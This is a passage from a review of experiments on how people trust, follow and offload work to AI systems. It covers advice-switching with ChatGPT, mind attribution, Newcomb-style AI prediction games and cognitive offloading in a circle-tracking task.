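Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each answer, the screen showed a choice presented as ChatGPT's, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers had actually matched each participant with one of ten people who had answered such questions earlier, and used that person's answers as the advice. This let them control the advice and made it about as accurate as the participants' first answers. Participants got 62.7% of their first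 answers right, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time.

The advice contradicted the participant's first answer on 38.6% of the questions, or about 15 out of 40. Participants switched to the advice on 58.3% of those questions. The follow rate, which also counts the questions where the advice matched the first answer, would be about 84%.

Switching neither helped nor hurt participants. When a question has only two possible answers, exactly one side of any disagreement is right, so if both sides are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. Someone who always switched would have scored about the same as someone who never did. Final accuracy was 63.1%. But participants had no way of knowing this. They thought the answers came from a system widely reported to be knowledgeable, so anyone who was guessing had good reason to prefer its answer. The 58% figure therefore does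 not show that people were too willing to follow the advice. It also does not show that the ChatGPT label had any special effect, since no group received the same answers under a human's name.

### Which attributions went with switching

Participants also rated ChatGPT's mind, half of them before the country questions and half after. They first rated its capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100, then its capacity for 20 mental states on the same scale. The researchers had chosen ten of these states to represent intelligence (attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning) and ten to represent experience (admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief and resentment).

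The ratings did fall into these two groups. ChatGPT scored an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Its average for consciousness was 22, though 43% of participants gave it the lowest possible rating.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often. An extra 10 points of attributed intelligence went with an estimated switch rate about 3 percentage points higher (coefficient 0.31, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.46). People who credited it with more experience switched less often, but this estimate was much less precise, and its interval only just excluded zero (coefficient −1.04, interval −2.04 to −0.04).

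Colombatto and colleagues planned for 200 participants but enlarged the sample when the first results were unclear, which makes ordinary significance tests less reliable. They therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how far the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses. The data raised the odds that attributed intelligence helps predict switching by a factor of about 635, and the odds that attributed experience does by a factor of about 108.

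On the country questions, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT were not more likely to switch to its answer, although researchers and commentators have often worried that they would be. The correlation between attributed consciousness and switching was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. This is good evidence against the worry in this setting, but it does not settle whether the true correlation was zero or slightly negative.

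Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. Another possible explanation comes from their survey of participants' habits. Participants who often used social AI, meaning companion apps such as Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and switched to its answers less often, while frequent users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa switched more often. Companion app users may differ from other people in many ways, and their opinions about machine consciousness may not be what made them keep their own answers.

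### Saying that one trusts it

At the end, participants rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice. Here the correlation with perceived consciousness was positive instead of negative. It was 0.25 for trust in ChatGPT's advice in general, but only 0.11 for trust on the country questions, where the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive.

People who gave higher trust ratings switched more. The correlation with switching was 0.58 for trust on the task and 0.41 for trust in general, far above the usual link between trust and dependence that Patton and Wickens describe. Participants rated their trust just after accepting or refusing advice on 40 questions, so they may have based their ratings on what they remembered doing.

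If attributed consciousness influenced switching only by raising general trust, we would expect the two to correlate at about 0.25 × 0.41, or +0.10. The actual correlation was −0.10. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people may voice trust in a machine and still act more cautiously towards it. A more mundane explanation is that some people rate everything generously. They would rate ChatGPT high on both consciousness and trust, so the two ratings would correlate even if neither affected the other. This habit could not inflate switching, because changing an answer about Colombia is not a rating.

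### Why better advice did not win more followers

Some participants happened to get more accurate advice than others, but they did not switch more often (the correlation was 0.06) or rate ChatGPT as more intelligent. Participants also did not become warier during the task. They switched on 56.9% of disagreements in the first half and 59.6% in the second.

Participants had little chance to find out whether the machine was right, so this result does not show that they were indifferent to its accuracy. The only feedback that Colombatto and colleagues describe was on the memory checks, and a participant unsure whether Colombia or Germany has more people cannot see that the advice about them is wrong. Colombatto and colleagues say that they did not design the task to detect learning, and they expect that errors might matter more in longer tasks or where wrong answers have consequences. The experiment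 therefore leaves open whether these people would have stopped following the advice after seeing the machine make mistakes.

People who received better answers did not think more highly of ChatGPT's mind, even if they rated it after the task, so the attributions did not come from the quality of the answers. People presumably formed their opinion beforehand, from their own use of chatbots or from ChatGPT's reputation. Everyone also read in the instructions that ChatGPT had drawn attention for "detailed and articulate responses" in many fields.

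### Whether attributed intelligence caused the switching

Colombatto and colleagues measured attributions but did not manipulate them, so the link with switching has several possible explanations. People may follow ChatGPT because they think it is intelligent. Or they may think it is intelligent because they have been following it, which would make their own behaviour seem reasonable. Average intelligence ratings were about the same whether people gave them before the country questions (58.5) or after (60.3), which is some evidence against the second explanation.

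A third factor could also explain both. Someone who knows little geography has reason to switch and may also be more impressed by anything that answers geography questions fluently. Participants did not rate their confidence in their first answers, although confidence is one of the main influences on how much people discount advice.

Randomised experiments can deal with these alternatives. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* used three videos based on Dennett's stances, all under five minutes long, with the same narrator and similar graphics. One explained how language models work (the physical stance), another explained what they are useful for (the design stance), and the third described them as potential companions with intentions (the intentional stance).

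In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video raised ratings of the models' cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 in the other groups. It raised ratings of their emotional capacities from 1.6 to 2.2. It did not raise trust, and people who had watched it reported less trust in the models' outputs than people who had watched the video about tools.

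In the follow-up, participants answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta. They agreed with it 76.6% of the time after the companion video and between 74.4% and 75.8% of the time in the other groups, a difference well within chance. The video about machines lowered agreement when Theta contradicted itself, for instance by saying that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the government has banned diving there. People who had watched the video agreed with such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall.

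People credited the machine with more intelligence but did not follow it more. However, the experiment was too small to test a link of the size Colombatto found. The half-point rise in perceived intelligence on a seven-point scale is about 9 points on a scale of 100. By Colombatto's estimate, that should raise switching by less than 3 percentage points, and the margin of error around each group's agreement rate was about 5 points. The companion video also raised attributions of emotion, which went with less switching in Colombatto's data, so the two changes could have offset each other. The experiment does make it unlikely that talk of companionship has a large effect on whether people accept a chatbot's answers to trivia.

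### Knowing, deciding and planning

Even if attributing intelligence to a machine does make people follow its advice, it isn't clear what participants were attributing. Four of the ten "intelligence" items were choosing, considering, deciding and planning. Saying that a machine plans may credit it with aims, while saying that it has a good memory is a claim about its information. Ratings of *deciding* correlated so closely with ratings of *memory* and *knowing* that *deciding* was among the strongest markers of the intelligence dimension.

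People may have meant little by "deciding", as when a chess player says the computer has decided to attack, or they may really think ChatGPT has purposes. Something can be intelligent without having purposes. Macrine holds that language models have a great deal of intelligence but don't generate goals, while a nematode worm generates goals with hardly any intelligence. Colombatto's combined score does not distinguish participants who see ChatGPT as a huge reference book from those who see it as a clever agent.

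The experience items do not fill the gap, because they measure feelings. Resentment comes close to an attitude towards somebody, but no item measures whether people think ChatGPT is for or against the user. Someone could rate ChatGPT 1 on every feeling and still suspect that it is steering them.

### An assistant beside a Reddit post

A more recent experiment, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), measured how intelligent a machine seemed separately from how much it seemed like a person with intentions. In July 2026, 270 American Reddit users installed a browser extension that showed them a page about updated COVID-19 vaccines, with a panel labelled "AI Assistant" beside the post. Participants believed the assistant was working live, but the researchers had prepared its text in advance with the language model Claude.

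The researchers varied two features at random. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topic and checked its facts, and it either did or did not give a short reason for its output. Afterwards participants filled in three kinds of scale:

- For *perceived intelligence*, they placed the assistant between five pairs of opposites, such as ignorant and knowledgeable, or foolish and sensible.
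- For *anthropomorphism*, or seeing a thing as personlike, they rated four statements: that the assistant feels like a person, that they think of it as a person, that it has its own personality, and that it has its own intentions.
- For *trust*, they rated its ability, integrity and benevolence separately, following Mayer and colleagues. A typical benevolence statement was "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind".

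Perceived intelligence averaged 3.8 out of 5. Anthropomorphism averaged only 2.6 out of 7, so most people did not see the panel as a person. Mao and colleagues then estimated how each perception was related to each kind of trust while holding the other perception constant. The figures below are standardised coefficients, so 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the perception were, on average, half a standard deviation higher on that kind of trust.

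| | Trust in ability | Trust in integrity | Trust in benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.651 | 0.493 | 0.364 |
| Seeing the assistant as personlike | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.335 |

People who saw the assistant as more intelligent had more trust in its ability, benevolence and integrity, and the link was strongest for ability. When Mao and colleagues compared people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, seeing it as personlike was clearly linked only to trust in its benevolence. The coefficients for ability and integrity were indistinguishable from zero. Without this adjustment for perceived intelligence, personlikeness correlated with trust in ability at 0.27. The pattern held when they reanalysed the answers as ranked categories instead of numbers.

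People who credited a machine with intelligence mainly had more performance trust in it, while seeing it as a person added only to the part of moral trust concerned with whose side it is on. Someone who wants to know whether Germany has more people than Colombia gains little from an adviser who cares about them, as long as the adviser knows the answer. The intelligence ratings in Colombatto's data therefore probably went with switching because they reflected confidence in ChatGPT's ability, whatever participants meant by "planning". Whether an adviser cares might matter more for advice on a friendship or a medical worry.

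Some of the agreement between Mao's scales comes from their wording. One item on the "intelligence" scale pairs "incompetent" with "competent", and one of the ability statements calls the assistant "highly capable", so the two scales were almost certain to be strongly linked. The benevolence statements likewise include a kind of intent, as does any definition of trust that includes goodwill.

The link with benevolence is still informative, because something with its own intentions could as easily work against its users as for them. Reddit users who saw the assistant as more like a person also tended to see it as friendly. However, only one of the four anthropomorphism statements mentions intentions, and Mao and colleagues did not analyse it separately. Their results therefore distinguish perceived intelligence from personlikeness more clearly than from intent.

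The study assigned participants to conditions at random, but its findings about trust are not experimental. The coefficients in the table describe how answers to one questionnaire were related, and no participant had to act on anything the assistant wrote. Showing three functions made people think the assistant was more versatile, which was the only main effect that remained after correction for the number of tests. Giving reasons for the output had almost no effect on how intelligent people thought the assistant was.

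### Making a chatbot warmer or more competent

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, instructed a Gemini chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, minimal, medium or maximal competence. The 58 people in this part of the study, mostly students, talked with all nine combinations about an assigned topic, such as biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each on seven-point scales.

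Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points but made no reliable difference to how human it seemed. Raising its warmth from minimal to maximal increased perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points but trust by only 0.6. Another 57 people talked with chatbots that varied in how much they seemed to share the user's feelings and how much they seemed to understand them. Both kinds of empathy made the chatbots seem more human, but only apparent understanding made people trust them somewhat more.

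These effects are causal and agree with the division in Mao's questionnaires, but they are not quite evidence about attributing intelligence. A chatbot instructed to be minimally competent presumably writes worse answers, so participants may have rated it lower because of the answers, without forming any view of its mind. Colombatto's participants, by contrast, saw only the name of a country on each question and had to assume for themselves how intelligent its source was.

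## Choosing between boxes after an AI is said to have predicted the choice

People who accepted ChatGPT's answers about populations may have thought it intelligent, or they may have been guessing and wanted a second opinion. An experiment can rule out the second explanation by giving no advice. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) told participants that an AI had predicted which of two options they would choose, and kept the prediction secret until they had chosen. They ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the first two, about 43% of those told about the AI's prediction gave up a guaranteed dollar.

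### Newcomb's problem

The task comes from a puzzle that William Newcomb stated in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, a person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Someone with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted this one. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the person to take both.

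Nozick described two arguments that both seem valid, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates them. One is that the AI has probably predicted the choice correctly, so people who take both boxes will probably get only $1,000, while people who take only the closed box will probably get the million. The other is that the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

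Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because it treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because it counts only what the choice can cause. The theories disagree only if the person has time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explains that earlier thinking might influence the prediction.

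*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) quotes Nozick's remark that people divided almost evenly and that many thought the other half silly. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey cited in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 31% favoured taking one box and 40% taking both.

### A dollar for certain

In Naito and Shirado's version, box A always contained $1 and box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take box B alone or both boxes, and they kept the money inside. They read that the AI's prediction had already determined what was in box B and that the contents could no longer change.

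| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. The AI made no predictions. In the first study, the program put $3 in box B for everyone in the AI group, so those who took only box B earned a dollar less than they could have.

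This design rules out several of the usual reasons for following a machine. The AI recommends neither option, so there is no advice to accept. Participants have to choose for themselves, so they cannot hand any work over to the machine. Only their own bonus is at stake, so they have little reason to want someone to share the blame. The main remaining reason is a belief that the machine can foresee their choice. Naito and Shirado did not say how accurate the AI was, so participants had to judge for themselves whether it could.

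In the first study, 100 people saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor and read that an AI had predicted their choice. Another 100 read that a random picker wheel had determined the contents of box B. In the AI group, 41% took only box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group.

The second study, with 601 people, showed that the effect did not require a robot. When participants read only that an "AI system" had made the prediction, 45.0% took box B alone, compared with 15.3% when a random generator filled the box. Another group first talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck and had instructions to end by saying it knew what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference, with 42.0% of this group taking only box B.

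Even when a random device filled the box, between 15% and 26% of people took only box B and left the dollar, perhaps because they were confused or liked to gamble. The AI's supposed prediction therefore raised that share by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points. Naito and Shirado combined the two studies and found that the AI multiplied the odds of taking only box B by 3.39. The odds are the number of people who did so divided by the number who did not. The combined figure averages two rather different results, since the odds about doubled in the first study and more than quadrupled in the second.

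Across both studies, this behaviour cost the people in the AI groups an average of 43 cents each. That is 10.7% of the $4 they could have earned if the AI always predicted "only B", and 42.9% of the $1 they could have earned if it always predicted "both".

### How accurate the AI would have to be

Leaving the dollar can make sense for someone who reasons evidentially. Suppose this person thinks the AI has a probability *p* of being right, whichever option they choose. The expected payoffs are:

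only box B: 3*p*

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Taking only box B pays more when 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. In the usual version of the problem, with $1,000 and $1 million, *p* need only be above 0.5005. Naito and Shirado reduced the prizes to amounts they could pay, which made leaving the dollar much harder to justify.

In the second study, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants imagined playing 100 times and estimated how often the AI would predict the option they had chosen. The average was about 62 in the AI groups and about 50 in the random groups. So people credited an AI they knew nothing about with some power to predict them, but their average estimate was too low to give taking only box B the higher expected value. At *p* = 0.62, the expected value is $1.86 for taking only box B and $2.14 for taking both.

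The average alone does not show that the people who left the dollar miscalculated. If 40 people in 100 thought the AI was right 80% of the time and the other 60 thought it was right half the time, the average would also be 62%, and the 40 would have a good evidential reason to take only box B. But the people who took only box B would then give estimates 30 points higher than those who took both, and Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the two groups (*p*-values of 0.080 without the chat and 0.634 with it). A modest difference could still exist, but it looks unlikely that most of the people who left the dollar did so because they had much more confidence in the AI's predictions than everyone else.

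The question they answered was also incomplete, because it covered only the option each person had taken. An evidential reasoner needs to estimate both the chance that the AI would foresee them taking only box B and the chance that it would foresee them taking both boxes. Taking only box B has the higher expected payoff when these two chances add up to more than 4/3. Someone might think the AI would foresee the first choice 62% of the time and the second 80% of the time. That person expects $1.86 from box B alone and $1.60 from both boxes. By this reasoning they are right to take only box B, although their answer of 62 appears to fall short of the threshold.

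Naito and Shirado think it unlikely that participants adjusted their estimates to justify their choices, since the participants had not yet seen the outcome. But someone who has just given up a dollar may want to believe the AI is accurate even before opening any box. That would have raised the estimates of people who took only box B, which makes the lack of a clear difference more surprising.

### What people did with the belief

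People who believe that an AI can predict their behaviour are crediting it with knowledge and reasoning, though Naito and Shirado, unlike Colombatto and colleagues, did not ask for ratings of intelligence. The difference between the AI and the random generator suggests that this belief mattered. Other research shows that people form it easily. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Participants rated the AI's predictions as more valid than the astrological ones by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the astrology more also tended to believe the AI more, though some of this correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. The researchers found no clear link between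 belief in the predictions and how analytically people thought.

In Naito and Shirado's experiments, people with similar estimates of the AI's accuracy made opposite choices, so they must have used those estimates differently. Naito and Shirado explain this by *predictive binding*, in which a person believes that the AI has foreseen what they expect to do and treats their final choice as bound to match that expectation. That person then compares only two outcomes, $3 for taking box B alone and $1 for taking both. Another person may agree that the AI has probably foreseen their intention, but realise that they can still change their mind and take the extra dollar.

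To test this explanation, Naito and Shirado fitted four mathematical models to the choices in the second study. In the best of the four, participants reason evidentially with some probability and otherwise treat the contents of box B as independent of their choice. The estimated probability of evidential reasoning was 68% with the AI and 44% with the random generator, but both estimates were very uncertain. The analysis gave an 82.6% chance that the AI increased the probability of evidential reasoning, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive. The best model also fitted poorly, scoring 713 on a measure where lower is better. A model with just two rates of leaving the dollar, one for the AI groups and one for the random groups, would score roughly 670. The evidence that people left the dollar because of the AI is therefore much stronger than the evidence that predictive binding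 was the reason.

People might instead leave the dollar because they half believe that doing so puts the $3 in the box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* offers this explanation for earlier experiments on Newcomb's problem. In one from 1992, Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program, and 65% of 40 participants took one box. In two newer experiments, people could do the equivalent by refusing $1,000, and 84.8% of 99 people did so in the first but only 33.7% of 92 in the second. For the second, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the machine used information collected before the game, and questions to check that participants understood what happens when the machine is wrong. They also switched recruitment websites, and they excluded about 70% of participants in each experiment for failing checks, so it is hard to know which change mattered.

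The researchers suspect that people tacitly mistake a very strong correlation for causation. Their imaginary machine had made two million predictions without an error. This explanation fits Naito and Shirado's participants less well, because they thought the AI was right only about 62% of the time.

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky argued instead that people who face an unknown often fail to consider each possibility separately. In their example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Many people compete when they know the other player's choice, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't know it. Likewise, someone might take both boxes if they could see that box B held $3, or that it was empty, but leave the dollar while the box is closed.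 Naito and Shirado could have tested this by showing some participants what was in the box. A general failure to think through the possibilities cannot be the whole explanation, because people were just as uncertain with the random generator, yet far fewer of them gave up the dollar.

### Human predictors

If people were deferring to authority, a human expert might affect them as much as an AI does. Naito and Shirado's third study asked 303 people to imagine three everyday versions of the problem. In one, a job applicant has finished interviewing at company XYZ and is invited to interview at ABC, an equally attractive company. XYZ has already decided whether to make an offer, and it makes offers only to applicants it predicts will not interview elsewhere. Declining ABC's interview cannot change that decision. Some participants read that the prediction came from an AI trained on past hiring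 data, others that it came from a personnel manager with years of experience, and others read a version that described no predictor.

Across the three scenarios, people gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases without a predictor, 26.7% with an AI and 36.6% with human experts, so the effect is not specific to machines. The scenarios gave reasons why each predictor might be accurate, which the box game did not, and nobody gained or lost money by choosing. An applicant might also decline the second interview out of loyalty or reluctance to go behind a manager's back. A paid box game with a human predictor would separate these motives better.

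"Authority" is also an odd word to use for a predictor that neither commands nor recommends anything. Naito and Shirado use "predictive authority" for the power to foresee behaviour that people grant a system, and they don't consider acting on it irrational. In the AI groups, people who felt more warmly about AI or believed in determinism were no more likely to leave the dollar. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI were more likely to leave it, as were people who liked taking risks. These comparisons were exploratory and covered many characteristics, but they give little support to the idea that people left the dollar because they liked AI or knew little about it.

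### Five rounds with a bad predictor

Unlike the population quiz, Naito and Shirado's fourth study let its 201 participants see whether the AI was right. They played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted "only B", and the share who left the dollar stayed about the same. For the other half, it always predicted "both", so anyone who took only box B got nothing.

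Among people whose AI always predicted "both", the share taking only box B fell from about 51% in the first round to about 31% in the fifth. The AI looked better because participants had changed their behaviour to match its prediction. Its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, although it had learned nothing.

Naito and Shirado stress that 31% was still twice the 15.3% they had found with the random generator. They overstate the result when they describe it as persistence after five failed predictions, because participants made their fifth choice after seeing only four results. The AI had been wrong all four times only for participants who had taken box B alone each time. Those who had switched back and forth had seen it succeed about as often as it failed. The 15.3% also came from a different study, in which people played once.

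Playing repeatedly also gives people a reason to leave the dollar. Nobody told the participants how the AI made its predictions, so they could reasonably think it learned from their earlier choices. If it did, taking only box B could lead it to predict the same choice in later rounds, which would put $3 in the box. Even a causal decision theorist could recommend taking only box B for this reason, except in the last round if the player knows it is the last. To find out how many people still believe in a failing predictor, researchers would need to announce the final round and compare the AI with a random generator over the same five rounds.

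## Handing part of a tracking task to an algorithm

In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), participants tracked moving circles on a screen, which takes sustained attention, and could leave as many of the circles as they liked to a computer program. The program offered no advice and had no reputation, so the obvious reason to use it was that it would do some of the work. Naito and Shirado's participants, by contrast, had no work to hand over to the AI.

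### How people decide to use an aid

Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. In a 2016 review, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined it as physical action that changes a task to make it less mentally demanding. The definition is broad. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) gives examples that include using a GPS device, setting a phone alert and tilting one's head to look at a rotated image. Task offloading is the narrower case in which a tool does part of the work.

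Risko and Gilbert also proposed a model of how people choose between relying on their own minds and using an aid, summarised in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* (Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2020). People consider their beliefs about the aid, such as how reliable it is, and about their own ability. Effort also matters, so people use an aid less when it is slow or awkward.

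Gilbert and colleagues tested the model with a memory game. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but had to remember to drag a few of them to another side. They could keep these exceptions in mind, or set reminders by moving each of those circles next to its destination at the start. The researchers report that people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, however good their memory really was. In one experiment, confidence was unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.01) but still predicted who set reminders.

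A later version of the game offered more points for remembering without a reminder. Suppose someone remembers 55% of the items unaided and 100% with reminders. If an item is worth 10 points from memory, relying on memory earns 5.5 points on average, which is better than a reminder worth 5 points but worse than one worth 6. Participants set reminders more often than would have maximized their points.

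People set too many reminders partly because they underrated their memories. But one group, whom the researchers had made overconfident with easy practice and praise, still set too many. Paying people for good performance reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. Since payment should motivate effort without changing what people believe about their memory, Gilbert and colleagues conclude that people were also avoiding effort. Participants also tended, out of habit, to keep using whichever method the researchers had first made them use.

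Low confidence seems to encourage offloading in some tasks but not in others. Grinschgl and colleagues gave 159 students three memory tests and, regardless of how they had done, told some that they had scored around the 21st percentile and others around the 79th. The students believed these scores, but both groups offloaded equally in the next task. In *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, people could write down letters as they heard them, and neither their confidence nor how effortful they rated writing predicted how often they did so.

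Still, in this account, many of the reasons people use a tool are unrelated to the tool itself. A person may rely on it more when tired or after a discouraging day, without thinking any better of it. The same may hold for advice from AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people's self-confidence contributes more to their reliance than their confidence in the AI does.

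### Tracking circles with a "computer partner"

Wahn and colleagues ran two experiments with 26 students in each. Each trial began with 19 circles, six of them highlighted as targets. The student clicked on as many targets as they wanted to track, from none to six. All the circles then turned the same grey and moved around for 11 seconds, after which the student had to find the chosen ones again. Students gained a point for each correct choice and lost a point for each wrong one. People can usually follow about four objects at once.

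After 25 trials alone, the students did 50 with a "computer partner" that tracked every target they had not picked. The partner's points and the student's went into one score. The program never made a mistake, but students in the first experiment did not know this. Those in the second read beforehand that it was software designed for the task and would track any number of targets with 100% accuracy.

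In the first experiment, students picked 3.42 targets on average when alone and 2.68 with the partner. In the second, the average fell from 3.35 to 2.19. Their accuracy on the targets they kept rose from 94% to 97% in the first experiment and from 93% to 97% in the second. Because the students always worked alone first, tiredness or practice might have caused these changes. But in an earlier experiment, 32 people did 100 trials of the same task without a partner, and neither the number of targets they chose nor their accuracy changed reliably.

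The program tracked more targets than these differences suggest. It took every target the student left, an average of 3.3 of the six in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. Students had left most of these untracked when they worked alone. Wahn and colleagues count as offloading only the targets that students tracked when alone but left to the program, about one per trial.

Students who knew that the program was perfect handed slightly more of the task to it, but the difference between the experiments could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.117). The data were only 1.27 times more likely if the information made no difference than if it did, so the experiments don't settle whether knowing this affects how much students hand over.

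### Why people kept some of the work

Students who knew that the program was flawless still tracked about two circles themselves, although they would have scored more by tracking none. They lost very little, averaging 5.78 points out of a possible 6 together with the program (Trierweiler, Wiese and Wahn, *The Role of Feedback in Cognitive Offloading during Human-Computer Collaboration*). Trierweiler and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 26 new participants and displayed the joint score after every trial. Participants handed no more circles to the program than before, and this time the data favoured "no difference" by a factor of 3.83. They could follow two circles almost perfectly, so they had little reason to hand those over.

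Wahn and colleagues suggested two further reasons why students kept part of the task. Students who handed over everything would have had to sit and watch 50 times, for 11 seconds each time. The students may also have felt obliged to do the task the researchers were paying them for.

To test these explanations, Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, gave students a second task. Whenever students left all six targets to the program, they could use the time to solve a puzzle on paper by deciding which of several drawings showed the same figure from another angle. The puzzle also needed visual attention, so nobody could do it properly while watching the circles.

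Each of the three experiments again had 26 students. In the first two, students earned 10 cents for each correct puzzle on top of a base payment of €15. If overall accuracy in the tracking task fell below 90%, they lost the bonus and €5 of the base payment. In the third, students could do the puzzles but earned no extra money for them. In the table, a reduction of 100% would mean students tracked nothing themselves. The first two figures are rough values calculated from the averages above.

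| Experiment | Told that the program was flawless | Other task | Reduction in students' own tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahn and colleagues, first | No | None | about 22% |
| Wahn and colleagues, second | Yes | None | about 35% |
| Wahn and Schmitz, first | No | Paid puzzles | 55% |
| Wahn and Schmitz, second | Yes | Paid puzzles | 85% |
| Wahn and Schmitz, third | Yes | Unpaid puzzles | 68% |

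With the puzzles available, students handed over the entire tracking task in 51%, 82% and 57% of trials in the three experiments. Students in the earlier study had always kept some of the targets. When Wahn and Schmitz analysed the two studies together, the availability of puzzles explained 28% of the variation in how much of the task students handed over, and information about the program's accuracy explained 8%.

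Wahn and Schmitz conclude that having another task is enough to increase offloading, even without a financial reward. The comparison between unpaid puzzles and no puzzles supports this, although the two conditions came from separate studies, not randomly assigned groups. Both studies used the same laboratory, equipment and experimenter. The evidence that money made no difference is weaker. Students handed 85% of their tracking to the algorithm with pay and 68% without, and with only 26 students per group, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

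Many of the students said they had wanted to avoid boredom, and the puzzles they took on were also hard work. This suggests that they handed over part of the task to choose what to attend to as much as to spare themselves effort.

### What students had to believe about the program

Leaving all the tracking to the program required some trust, though of a limited kind. Under the payment rules, a student who handed over every trial and solved every puzzle would receive €20 if the program was accurate and €10 if it was not, compared with €15 for ignoring the puzzles. If *p* is the chance that the program is accurate enough, handing everything over pays more when

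20*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 15

that is, when *p* is above one half. A student therefore had to think only that the program would more likely than not do its job. That is performance trust, and it fits Mayer and colleagues' definition, because the student had something to lose and could not watch the circles while doing a puzzle.

This may be why information about accuracy clearly mattered in the second study and not in the first. Without puzzles, students had no money at stake and could watch the program. In the first experiment, where nobody had assured them that it was accurate, 19% said they had watched it, and they stopped after a few trials. With paid puzzles, a mistaken opinion of the program could cost students €5, and telling them it was flawless raised the share of trials they handed over completely from 51% to 82%.

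Questionnaires were less informative. In the 2023 experiments, neither students' trust in automation nor their ratings of the program's reliability and competence predicted how much they offloaded. When Wahn and Schmitz pooled all 104 students from the four experiments that had either no puzzles or paid ones, the competence ratings modestly predicted offloading. The answers to the three questions about trust in automation were too inconsistent to use.

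The students did not need to believe that the program was clever or on their side. It had one narrow job, and its description mentioned only its accuracy. They also did not treat it quite as they would a colleague. In *Play fair*, by Wahn and Wiese, participants did the same task with what they thought was a person in another room. Of the 24 people analysed, 18 said they had tried to divide the work equally out of fairness. Participants also gave the supposed person easier targets than students had given the program. The evidence that they handed over fewer targets was weaker (*p* = 0.074), and they thought the person less capable, so fairness was not the only difference. Wahn has since tried the task with a social robot called MAKI, and participants divided the work with it much as they did with the program.

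Students also stayed responsible for the result. They decided on every trial how much to hand over, their score included the program's points, and in the paid experiments a failure by the program would have cost them their own money, so they had nothing to gain from blaming it. This makes the tracking task an unusually clear case of task offloading. Performance trust was a condition for handing over work, and the other causes can explain very little of it.

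The setup was also artificial in that the program never made mistakes, so the experiments could not show whether people would take work back after seeing some. Wahn and Schmitz think people might do so, or might trust the program without monitoring it and never notice its errors.

### Handing work to a language model

Wahn and Schmitz say their conclusions apply to simple algorithms that do not learn, not to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A student could describe the tracking program with one number, its accuracy. A chatbot may answer one question well and get the next wrong, so knowing that it is usually right does not tell the user which answers to check.

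In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues review what happens to people who offload mental work to AI. They distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from basic abilities such as working memory and attention, and they expect AI to weaken the skills that people hand over completely. In one study they describe, high-school students who could have an AI solve their mathematics exercises did better on the exercises than students without AI, but worse on a later test taken without AI. Students whose AI tutor probed their understanding instead of giving answers did no worse on the test than those who had practised without AI.

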